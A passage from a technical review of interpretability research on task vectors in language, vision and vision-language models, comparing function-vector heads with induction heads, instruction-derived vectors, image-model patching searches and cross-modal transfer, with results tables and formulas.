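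The same post warns that cleaning is partly a form of training. A cleaned vector can outperform the original, which suggests that cleaning may find features that can make the model perform the task, whether or not the model normally uses them. In one test on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, cleaning a vector for translating single words from English to Spanish lowered its loss on whole sentences from 18.1 to 14.7. Kharlapenko and colleagues' later analysis partly answers this concern, since it also found both kinds of feature by measuring their effects in prompts with demonstrations. But a few features were far from enough to account for the behaviour. The researchers needed about 500 combinations of feature and token type to preserve 60% of the model's performance, and they examined only the later layers.

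### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before anyone described function vectors, Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. These heads copy from the prompt and need no representation of the task. If they accounted for most in-context learning, function vectors would be a minor side effect.

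Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. They measured induction by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and checking how strongly each head attended to the token it would need to copy. For function-vector heads, they used Todd and colleagues' causal score. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

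They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over all the tasks. This tests whether the heads are necessary, which most task-vector experiments don't do. Disabling either kind reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations, but disabling function-vector heads reduced it more. Because the scores are related, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test and spared any head that was in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

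The earlier conclusion rested on a different measure. Olsson and colleagues had compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Predicting the next words of a long text apparently takes a different ability from inferring a task from ten examples.

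Yin and Steinhardt's comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The causal score selects heads for their effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations, and the test measures accuracy on the same kind of prompt, whereas the induction score is based on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Also, a head can be necessary even if it does not contribute one fixed vector per task.

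Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads in seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their causal scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. This suggestion doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Some heads may also do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because they attend to more things.

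### Instructions instead of demonstrations

If a vector encodes the task itself, the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" should produce much the same vector as a list of countries and capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*. They had a large model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for comparison they used text without task information, such as encyclopedia passages or instructions for other tasks. They scored attention heads by Todd and colleagues' method and built a function vector from the top 20.

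In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%. But they came mostly from different heads than the demonstration vectors. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared only 7 heads in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and only 4 in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. That is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 in models of this size would share less than one head on average. The causal scores for instructions were also lower, so the information appears to be spread over more heads.

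Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that each contributes something the other lacks. To check this, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some cases that worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain may have come from a larger shift in the same direction.

They also built mixed vectors, using the heads selected for one kind of prompt and those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Both mixtures did worse than the normal vectors, but the drop was usually smaller for instruction heads with demonstration outputs than for the reverse. This suggests that the heads that matter for instructions also carry some task information from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads contribute less when the prompt is an instruction.

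Demonstration vectors worked in models with and without post-training, but instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models. When Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the base versions of the same models, accuracy rose substantially in three of the base models. The base models could evidently use an instruction vector to perform a task even where they were poor at producing one from an instruction.

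Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that no common representation exists. They injected every vector a third of the way through the network, which was a poor choice for the original Llama-3.1-8B, but choosing the best layer raised the accuracies without changing the overall pattern. A stronger objection is that they compared only function vectors. Different heads could write similar information into the hidden state, and a whole-state vector would include it whichever heads it came from. In the heads that both kinds of prompt used, the average outputs became more alike in later layers, which would be consistent with this.

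### A harder test: negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both kinds of vector on tasks that require some analysis of a sentence: finding a negation cue or its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". They used GPT-J and a more recent model, Qwen3-4B. Like Todd and colleagues, they scored the vectors only on sentences the model got right with ten demonstrations.

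The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the cue, much as they did for antonyms. They reached 0 to 50% for the scope, depending on the model, the kind of vector and whether the model had to copy out the scope, bracket it or give only its last word. Whole hidden states did better than function vectors on the scope task. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this may be because replacing a state removes whatever earlier layers had computed, while adding a vector cannot.

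The good result for cues may overstate how well the vectors convey the task. The sentences contained only three cues ("not", "no" and "n't"), and the whole-state vectors worked best in late layers. A late hidden state might already contain "not" as an answer, so patching it in would often produce the right answer without conveying any task.

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the poor result on scope. Answers of several words may be hard to produce from a vector, or the models may not learn scope from the demonstrations. Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when it had to give only the last word. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J got 24.5% of these last words right and Qwen3-4B got 32.6%, while a simple baseline reached 56.9%. The models may have answered even the retained sentences correctly for the wrong reasons, in which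 case there was no clear task for a vector to capture.

### Judging and improving the extracted vector

Researchers usually judged task vectors by accuracy, but a poor score can mean either that the model has no compact representation of the task or that the researcher extracted it badly. For example, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if its accuracy is close to that of ordinary prompting and higher than with no demonstrations.

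Kwon and colleagues used their stricter measure, the gap between the model's answer probabilities with the vector and with demonstrations, to design a new method. Let h₀(x) be the last token's final-layer state for a query x with no demonstrations, and h_S(x) the same state with demonstrations S. A good vector should supply the difference between them. Kwon and colleagues estimate that difference with a matrix W, which they fit on 256 queries without using the correct answers:

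v(x) = W h₀(x)

W = argmin Σⱼ ‖h_S(xⱼ) − h₀(xⱼ) − W h₀(xⱼ)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The last term keeps the entries of W small. The researchers called the result a Linear Task Vector and tested it on eight text-classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy for two of their five models.

| Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
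| Whole hidden state | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Linear Task Vector | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The new method recovered 85% of the gain from demonstrations in the first model and 62% in the second, compared with 43% and 38% for whole hidden states. As intended, it also had the smallest probability gap on all eight datasets in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Better extraction therefore helps a great deal, which supports the view that earlier failures came from the extraction method.

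But the result probably no longer supports the original hypothesis. The vector v(x) changes with every query, and only the matrix W stays fixed for the task. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, W has nearly 17 million entries, whereas a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The split into y = F(x, z) was informative because z was small, but here W takes the place of z and is much larger. Kwon and colleagues also add the vector at the final layer, where only the output step remains. This corrects the model's answer but does not show that the layers can execute a task from a compact code.

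An experiment with two sizes of Qwen-2.5 fits this reading. Kwon and colleagues derived the vectors from the 72-billion-parameter model and, after a small change to the method, used them in the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% with its own vectors to 80.0% with the larger model's. But accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2% on TREC, a question-classification dataset where the larger model, when given demonstrations, does worse than the smaller one. The transferred vectors seem to have made the smaller model answer more like the larger one, even where the larger one is wrong.

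## Do models trained only on images form task vectors?

Every vector described so far came from a language model, and most came from the last token of a prompt. Hojel and colleagues looked for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, the image-only model that Bar and colleagues developed for visual prompting. On four image tasks, they found sets of averaged activations that could replace the demonstration. These sets span much of the network, though, and the researchers needed correct answers to find them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in another image-only model, so the evidence comes almost entirely from one network.

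### How MAE-VQGAN completes a grid

MAE-VQGAN combines two earlier designs. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in missing patches of images. VQGAN provides a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, each representing a small piece of an image, and a decoder that turns tokens back into an image. Bar and colleagues hid random patches of figures and trained the model to predict the visual token for each hidden patch. To complete a grid, the model picks the most probable token for each patch of the empty cell, and VQGAN's decoder converts these tokens into an image.

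The transformer has 24 encoder layers and 8 decoder layers, each with 16 attention heads. Each grid cell covers 7 by 7 patches, or 49 tokens. The encoder processes the three filled cells and a CLS token, which does not belong to any part of the picture. The decoder then adds 49 mask tokens as placeholders for the empty cell, and the model computes its answer from their final states.

Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues took their vectors from the last token. MAE-VQGAN has no equivalent of that token because it does not process its patches in order. It produces its answer at 49 mask tokens at once, and these are added only after the first 24 layers. Task information might collect in the CLS token, the query's patches, the mask tokens or some combination of them.

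Hojel and colleagues therefore let the task code z be a set of vectors, each the output of one attention head at one token. The rest of the hypothesis is the same as for text.

### Scoring activations

To get a first impression of where such vectors might be, Hojel and colleagues scored every position i, meaning one head in one layer at one token, by its variance across tasks divided by its variance within a task:

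ρ(i) = Σₑ Var(h_all[e]) / [ (1/n) Σⱼ Σₑ Var(h_j[e]) ]

The head's output h is a list of numbers indexed by e. The top line uses runs from all n tasks together, and the bottom line averages the variance within each task j.

Suppose two heads each output two numbers, and an experimenter prompts the model with three photographs for each of two tasks. These figures are invented:

| Photograph | Head A, segmentation | Head A, colourisation | Head B, segmentation | Head B, colourisation |
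|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bus | (6, 2) | (2, 2) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Chair | (7, 3) | (3, 3) | (9, 6) | (9, 6) |

Within either task, each of head A's two numbers has a variance of 0.67, for a total of 1.33. Over all six runs, the first number has a variance of 4.67 and the second still has 0.67, for a total of 5.33. Head A's score is therefore 5.33 / 1.33 = 4. Head B varies more than head A, but it varies with the photograph and in the same way for both tasks, so its score is 1.

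For the real model, Hojel and colleagues used 100 prompts built from Pascal-5i, a standard segmentation dataset. A decoder head in layer 26 scored highest, at 2.17, followed by an encoder head in layer 11, at 1.08. The lowest scores were around 0.02. The researchers presumably rescaled the ratio, perhaps by taking its logarithm, which would leave the ranking unchanged. With equally many runs per task, the variance over all runs is at least as large as the average variance within tasks, so the plain ratio cannot be below 1.

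In a two-dimensional plot, the top head's outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. A low-ranked head's outputs formed many small clusters that seemed to follow the pictures' content. The top head's silhouette score, which measures how compact and separate clusters are, was 0.36 out of a maximum of 1, so its clusters are distinct but fairly loose.

Hojel and colleagues warn that the score also picks up colour, and this applies to all four of their tasks. The prompts include a two-colour mask for segmentation, a grey photograph for colourisation, a dim photograph for the low-light task, and a photograph with a black square for in-painting. A head that tracked only colour might therefore separate all four tasks.

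Their own results support the warning. When they patched in the averages at the highest-scoring positions, the model did worse on every task than when they patched at random positions. They suspect that the model also needs activations that encode the grid's layout, which a score designed to find differences between tasks would miss.

### Searching for the right positions

The main method tests sets of positions by their effect on the output. Hojel and colleagues first ran the model normally, with a demonstration, and averaged every head's output at every relevant token for each task. This gave them an average μ(i, j) for each position i and task j. They then ran the model on a query alone, in its usual place at the bottom left, and omitted the top row, which cut the computation by 22.5%. In these runs, they replaced the head's output at some positions with the average for the task, using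 a search to choose the positions.

They reduced the number of choices by grouping the tokens. Each encoder head has two groups, the CLS token and the 49 query patches. Each decoder head has a third, the 49 mask tokens. The resulting 1,152 groups can form 2^1,152 possible sets, far too many to test. Todd and colleagues' causal mediation analysis avoids this problem by scoring each component separately, but it can miss activations that work only in combination.

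The search instead gives each group i a probability pᵢ of being in the set. A learned number θᵢ determines this probability:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵢ))

Every θᵢ starts at −1, so every group starts with a probability of about 27%. The search draws a random set z from these probabilities, runs the model and measures the loss L, the error on the task. The goal is a set of probabilities that gives a low expected loss. REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, estimates the direction in which to move them:

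∇E[L] = E[ L · ∇ log p(z) ]

For a single group, this works out as

∂E[L] / ∂θᵢ = pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) (average loss with i patched − average loss with i unpatched)

Suppose the average loss is 0.5 when a group is in the set and 0.9 when it is not. If the group has a 0.27 probability of being in the set, the gradient with respect to θᵢ is 0.27 × 0.73 × (0.5 − 0.9), or about −0.08. Gradient descent therefore increases θᵢ, which makes the group more likely to be in the next set. Both averages are over random choices of the other groups, so the method measures what a group contributes alongside other groups.

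Each of the search's 600 steps used 10 training images with their correct outputs and drew 32 sets for each image, so a step took 320 runs of the model and the whole search took 192,000. Every 50 steps, Hojel and colleagues tested the current version on held-out images and kept the best one so far. They call these images a "held-out test set" but also write that they used only training examples to find task vectors. If any of these images were also in the final evaluation, the scores would be slightly too high.

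In a second version, which they call multi-task, they learned one set of positions for all the tasks together. To keep the total at 10 images, this search used two from each of the four tasks and two from a fifth task, which was to copy the query unchanged. In both versions, the search chooses only where to patch. The values are still averages from ordinary runs, so the search cannot add anything to a vector that the model did not produce. By contrast, when Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned text vectors, they adjusted the values too.

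### Patching compared with one demonstration

All four tasks used Pascal-5i photographs. The researchers halved the photograph's brightness for low-light enhancement, covered a random square of it with black for in-painting, and converted it to greyscale for colourisation. The correct output in these three tasks was the original photograph, and they scored the results by mean squared error, where lower is better. They scored segmentation, the fourth task, by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the predicted and true masks by the area that either covers, so a perfect mask scores 1.

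| Method | Segmentation (mIoU, higher is better) | Low light (error) | Colourisation (error) | In-painting (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, no patching | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Patching, positions chosen for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Patching, positions shared by all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search, each task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
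| Causal mediation, each task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Highest-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |

The greedy search, a simpler alternative, tries 100 random sets in the 17 highest-scoring layers, keeps the best, and then changes one choice at a time as long as this helps. For causal mediation, Hojel and colleagues patched the quarter of activations with the highest individual effects.

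With positions chosen for each task, patching beat the demonstration on all four tasks. The error fell by 33% for low light, 27% for colourisation and 13% for in-painting. Patching at random positions did very badly, so averages from the right task must also go in the right positions. The evaluation used 1,000 prompt-query pairs from each of the dataset's four parts, so the chosen positions work on many more images than the 10 used in the search.

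Hojel and colleagues conclude from this that task vectors exist in the model and work better than the original prompts, though the evidence that they exist is stronger than the evidence that they work better.

One reason is that the patched run uses more data. The ordinary run has a single labelled pair, while the patched run uses averages over 100 prompts, each with its own demonstration, and 10 more labelled images for the search. The researchers note that the original model's results depend heavily on which demonstration it is given, and averaging removes that source of error. A fairer baseline would have had the same data. Bar and colleagues had already proposed running the model with several different prompts and averaging the predictions, and *E-InMeMo* (2025) describes a way to improve the images in the prompt while keeping the same model frozen, but the table includes no baseline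 of this kind.

The choice of error measure also matters. When an object could plausibly be several colours, a dull average of them gives the lowest expected squared error but looks wrong. In Bar and colleagues' results, for example, a plain masked autoencoder trained on the same figures to predict pixels directly had a lower colourisation error than MAE-VQGAN (0.43 against 0.67) but did worse on LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look to people (0.55 against 0.40, where lower is better). Hojel and colleagues' search minimises squared error, which they also use to score its results. They acknowledge that some of the patched outputs for low light are muted or blurry, perhaps for this reason. Colourisation may be especially easy to improve in this way. When Hojel and colleagues restricted the greedy search to randomly chosen layers, it still reached 0.568 on colourisation, better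 than the demonstration, but only 0.090 on segmentation.

Segmentation avoids this problem, but the gain there is very small. Patching was better on two parts of the dataset (0.38 against 0.35, and 0.32 against 0.29) and equal on the other two. Even this gain seems to depend on whether the search groups tokens. A version that treated every token separately scored 0.350 on segmentation. The version with grouped tokens, which Hojel and colleagues describe as their method, scored 0.338, the same as one demonstration. The main results seem to use the better version for each task.

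### Evidence from shared positions

The multi-task version gives the clearest evidence that the vectors encode tasks, because it uses the same positions for every task and changes only the vectors. When each task has its own positions, the choice of positions could carry some of the task information. Patching certain positions might disrupt the network in a way that suits one task, whatever vectors are inserted. With shared positions, one set of vectors produced masks and another produced colour photographs, so the vectors must carry the information about which output to produce.

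On this stricter test, patching still beat the original model for low light and colourisation, but no longer for segmentation (0.325 against 0.338) or in-painting (0.558 against 0.550), where the differences were smaller than the variation between parts of the dataset. The vectors can evidently replace a demonstration, which is what matters for the task-vector hypothesis, but the evidence that they improve on one is much weaker.

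It is harder to tell how specific the vectors are. The low-light, colourisation and in-painting tasks all require a natural-looking version of the query, and the flaw is visible in the query. A single instruction to restore the photograph might therefore serve for all three. Only segmentation clearly requires a different instruction. In a small trial of adding vectors together, Hojel and colleagues put the segmentation vectors into runs on photographs with a black square, and the model produced masks, although these had holes. That suggests that the vectors can determine the task even when the query resembles the input for another one. A similar test among the three restoration tasks, such as putting the low-light vectors into runs on grey photographs, would be more informative.

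Two other comparisons from the text experiments are missing. One is the model's score on a query with neither demonstration nor patches, which in text showed how much the vector added. Random patching is only a partial substitute, because it may also damage computations unrelated to the task. The other is Hendel and colleagues' conflict test, in which the prompt demonstrated one task and the vector encoded another. The closest run combined a demonstration with vectors for the same task. It scored 0.346 on segmentation, with errors of 0.496 for low light, 0.490 for colourisation and 0.454 for in-painting. Adding the demonstration to the vectors helped only with in-painting and slightly hurt the other three. Hojel and colleagues infer that the demonstration adds no information once the vectors are in place.

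MAE-VQGAN makes weak use of its demonstrations, which also makes them easier to replace. *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly Good at Visual In-Context Learning* (Oorloff, Sindagi and colleagues, 2025) gave the model the query and its correct answer as the demonstration, so it only had to copy the answer. It still struggled to produce the right mask. A network that found the most similar demonstration and adapted its answer could do this easily. The failure is consistent with the view that the model takes little more from a demonstration than the general task, but also with the simpler explanation that it makes poor use of everything in its prompt.

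### Where the vectors are

To find out which part of the network matters, Hojel and colleagues repeated the search for segmentation with patches allowed only in the encoder or only in the decoder, and did the same with the greedy search. The table gives averages over the four parts of the dataset.

| Search | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.125 | 0.310 | 0.325 |
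| Greedy | 0.188 | 0.260 | 0.320 |

They conclude that intervening in both the encoder and the decoder is essential and that the model computes the task in a distributed way. The greedy search supports this reasonably well, but with REINFORCE, intervening in the decoder alone came close to the full result. The 0.325 in the last column may be too low a standard, because the paper labels the figures behind it as task-specific, yet they are identical to those for shared positions. Compared with the task-specific result of 0.353, leaving out the encoder lowers the score by about 0.04. So the encoder helps somewhat, but most of the effect comes from the eight decoder layers.

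This differs from the early language results, where vectors worked best at early or middle layers and lost their effect near the end. An architectural explanation is that the decoder contains the mask tokens, where the answer forms, while the encoder has nothing at that location to patch. But a patch so close to the output could also supply part of the answer instead of the task. For instance, an average over many segmentation prompts might contain a rough blob in the middle of the cell, where objects in photographs often are. This cannot be the whole effect, since the patched model's masks follow the particular object's outlines, including some fine details. As a rough comparison, copying the demonstration's mask scored between 0.13 and 0.18 in Bar and colleagues' tests.

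A token's position in the image also matters. When the researchers patched either all of a head's tokens or none, the segmentation score fell to 0.245, and errors on the other three tasks were roughly twice those of the finer searches. Apparently, a head's average output can be useful at the query but not at the mask tokens, or the reverse.

z is therefore much larger here than in text. GPT-J's function vector is the sum of ten head outputs at one token. The image search starts by patching about 310 of the 1,152 groups, which together contain thousands of head outputs, and its loss function has no penalty for patching more. A z this large could in principle hold a copy of the demonstrations, but averaging over 100 prompts removes almost everything specific to any single demonstration. The average can still keep much of what all the prompts share, including the grid layout and the typical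 look of an output, and the experiments do not separate these from the task.

### The same search in a language model

Hojel and colleagues also applied their search to Llama 2 7B on three text tasks and compared the results with those Todd and colleagues obtained by causal mediation analysis.

| Method | Landmark to country | Present to past tense | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.047 |
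| Two demonstrations | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.920 |
| Ten demonstrations | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Causal mediation, no demonstrations | 0.691 | 0.880 | 0.825 |
| REINFORCE search, no demonstrations | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.952 |

The search beat causal mediation by 10 to 17 percentage points and did slightly better than ten demonstrations on two of the tasks. Searching for a good combination also works better in text, much as Da Silva and colleagues got better function vectors by trying more settings, so its success with images is partly due to the search method itself.

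Causal mediation was nevertheless much less effective in the image model than in Llama 2, where it reached 79–91% of the accuracy achieved with ten demonstrations. In MAE-VQGAN, it did worse than one demonstration on every task, and its in-painting error was more than three times that of the search. This would be expected if task information in the image model depends more on many activations acting together. But the comparison is loose because Todd and colleagues added the outputs of a few heads at one token, while the image version replaced a quarter of all the activations it considered, which could itself have reduced performance.

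### Other image-only models

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) reviews earlier work on extracting task vectors from models that process images. It lists only one study of an image-only model, by Hojel and colleagues, and the rest used models that also handle text. There appears to be no published replication in Painter, in the large vision models that followed it, or in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

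These models differ enough from MAE-VQGAN for a replication to be worthwhile. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes the main differences. Painter also fills in grids, but it was trained on a carefully selected set of vision tasks and predicts pixel colours directly, without visual tokens. LVM learned from 50 computer-vision datasets arranged as sequences of images, and DeLVM is a smaller version with 300 million parameters. The sequence models would make the most useful test because they process images in order, so researchers could try the last-token method on them. If it worked, the scattered vectors in MAE-VQGAN would probably reflect its architecture more than anything about vision. *What You Show Is Not What You Get* (2026) examines a related question, how segmentation models follow their demonstrations.

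A diffusion model can perform visual prompting without any task vector. Oorloff and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and changed how some of its attention layers compute the output:

softmax( Q_C K_Aᵀ / (τ√d) ) V_B

A and B are the demonstration's input and output, C is the query, d is the length of the vectors and τ controls how selective the attention is. For each patch of the query, the layer finds similar patches in A and takes information from the matching places in B. With one demonstration, this scored 8.9 percentage points higher on segmentation than Bar and colleagues' method, and using five demonstrations added another 11.6 points. The method resembles the nearest-neighbour approach that the two-stage account excludes, since it returns to the demonstration for every patch. The result shows that good visual prompting does not require a compressed task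 representation, but it does not show what a network trained for visual prompting does, because the researchers imposed this pattern of attention themselves.

The closest related finding in image-only networks comes from Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*. They worked with ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They passed each grid separately through a frozen image encoder E and averaged the differences between outputs and inputs:

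v = (1/K) Σᵢ [ E(yᵢ) − E(xᵢ) ]

If v reflects the rule, differences from the same puzzle should resemble each other. To test this, Haim and McNamee assigned each pair's difference to the puzzle whose average difference was closest, out of 794 puzzles. With DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, 87.2% of the assignments were correct, compared with 86.9% for a masked autoencoder of the kind used in MAE-VQGAN. Raw pixels gave 43.9%, an untrained network gave 38.3%, and guessing would give 0.13%.

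They also controlled for colour, which Hojel and colleagues did not do for their score. They recoloured every pair at random, using the same new colours for its input and output, so that colour no longer distinguished one puzzle from another. The trained encoders still got 75.5–77.5% right. An image-only network can therefore represent a change between two pictures without relying on colour alone.

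But v is not a task vector in the sense used here. The encoder processed one grid at a time, with no prompt to learn from, and Haim and McNamee did the subtraction themselves. The encoder also couldn't use v to produce answers, so they had to train a separate diffusion model on more than 166,000 puzzles. After further training on each new puzzle, this model predicted more cells correctly from v than an equivalent model did from the complete demonstrations, so v evidently keeps much of what matters about the rule.

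### Representations trained for the purpose

Some vision models have task representations by design. Iris, a medical model described in *Show and Segment* (2025), has a module that turns a three-dimensional scan and its mask into a small set of vectors called a task embedding. A second module uses the embedding to segment a new scan. The first module serves as G and the second as F, so the two-stage split is built into the architecture. Iris's success shows that a small task embedding can be enough for segmentation, but it gives no reason to expect one in a network without a module built to produce it.

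Other models have no function G. *Virtual Task Prompting for Multi-Task Scene Understanding* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses "task vectors" to mean vectors fed into an image model alongside the patches. The model learns the starting values of these vectors from labelled data, together with the rest of the network, for up to 13 tasks fixed in advance. It uses no demonstrations, and a new task would require new training. The shared name can mislead, as it can with vectors of weight differences.

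MAE-VQGAN had no such module and no labels for its tasks. Bar and colleagues trained it only to fill in missing parts of images, mostly figures from research papers, so any task representation formed as a by-product. Hojel and colleagues did use correct answers, but only to choose which of the model's own averaged activations to patch.

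## Does a task given in text carry over to images inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can receive the same task in either form. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) recorded a task vector while such a model processed text demonstrations, then patched it in while the model processed an image. The model often performed the task on the image. However, most of their tasks require recognising what an image shows and recalling a fact about it, and a language model can already do the recall. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models use largely different components for the text and image versions of a task.

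### From text demonstrations to an image query

One task in the first version of Luo, Darrell and Bar's *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal* (2024) was to name a country's capital. In one example, the demonstrations were five text pairs, such as Peru and Lima, with each country after the label "Q:" and each capital after "A:". The researchers ran the model on this text and recorded the hidden state after a chosen layer at the last delimiter, the colon between the final input and its answer.

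They then started a new run with a picture of the French flag and no demonstrations or instruction. At the same layer, they replaced the state of the colon after the picture with the recorded one, and the model answered "Paris". Without the patch it answered "France". It also answered "France" when the prompt included the five text pairs before the flag.

The first run contained no image and did not mention France, so the vector could supply the task but not the country, which the model had to get from the flag. Luo and colleagues call the procedure cross-modal patching, where a modality is a form of input such as text or images.

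The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are late-fusion models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model (Vicuna for LLaVA-v1.5 and Mistral for Idefics2). Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model, in which a single transformer is trained to process text and images together from the start. LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from image demonstrations, so it has no scores for them.

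The six tasks were country to capital, country to currency, animal to Latin name, animal to the word for its young, food to colour, and food to flavour. Each had 100 test items, and each prompt had five demonstrations. For each model, the researchers chose the layer with the best average accuracy on separate data. An answer counted as correct only if its first token matched the expected one.

| Method, all with image queries | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
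|---|---|---|---|
| No task information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Most common answer in the examples | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Text examples, prompting | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Text examples, patching | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples, prompting | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Image examples, patching | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Patching the text vector raised accuracy by 14 to 33 percentage points over putting the same text examples in the prompt. Text prompting is a weak baseline here, since it hardly beats repeating the most common answer. With text prompting, the model tended to caption the image or repeat parts of the prompt. Luo and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that prompts mixing text pairs with an image query may be unlike the training data. The model could apply the task from the vector but failed to apply it from the prompt, so the gain doesn't show that the vector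 contained more information than the examples.

Prompting with image examples is a fairer standard, and Idefics2 does reasonably well with it. The results by task show where the text vector helped:

| Task, Idefics2 | Most common answer | Image prompting | Image patching | Text patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Country to currency | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
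| Animal to Latin name | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Animal to its young | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Food to colour | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Food to flavour | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Text patching did better than image prompting on four tasks and worse on both country tasks. Its higher average comes entirely from the task of naming an animal's young; over the other five tasks, it averages 0.48 and image prompting averages 0.49. The flavour result is weak evidence of transfer, because always giving the most common flavour scores 0.31. The results for capitals and Latin names are more convincing, because always giving the most common answer scores zero on both.

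### What the image vector loses

Replacing image demonstrations with a vector lowered Idefics2's average accuracy from 0.43 to 0.31, so the vector evidently lacks some information that the model uses. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, later layers can return to them for details such as the expected form of a currency's name. The loss varied a lot by task, with accuracy falling by half on flavours but barely changing on Latin names.

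The text-derived vector is the same size as the image-derived one and reached 0.51 on the same image queries, so a single vector is large enough for these tasks. The shortfall has more to do with what the model puts into the vector when the examples are images. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples need an extra recognition step. A Greek flag paired with "Athens" demonstrates the task of naming a country's capital only if the model first recognises Greece, and mistakes in this step would make the vector noisier.

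They also patched vectors in every combination of modalities, which supports this explanation:

| Vector from → query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images → image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Text → image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Text → text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Images → text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Text-derived vectors also did better on text queries, so their advantage comes from text being the better source for these tasks. Nothing suggests that crossing modalities itself helps. Transfer also works from images to text. With a vector derived from pictures of flags, Idefics2 reached an accuracy of 0.81 on capitals when the query was a country's name.

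The size of the loss depends partly on the method. When the researchers switched Idefics2 to its own recommended prompt format, image patching reached 0.78 on capitals, slightly above the 0.74 of image prompting. But it fell to 0.02 on colours and 0.01 on flavours, and its average dropped to 0.22. The single layer used for all six tasks may suit some of them badly. Text patching was steadier and averaged 0.54 in this format.

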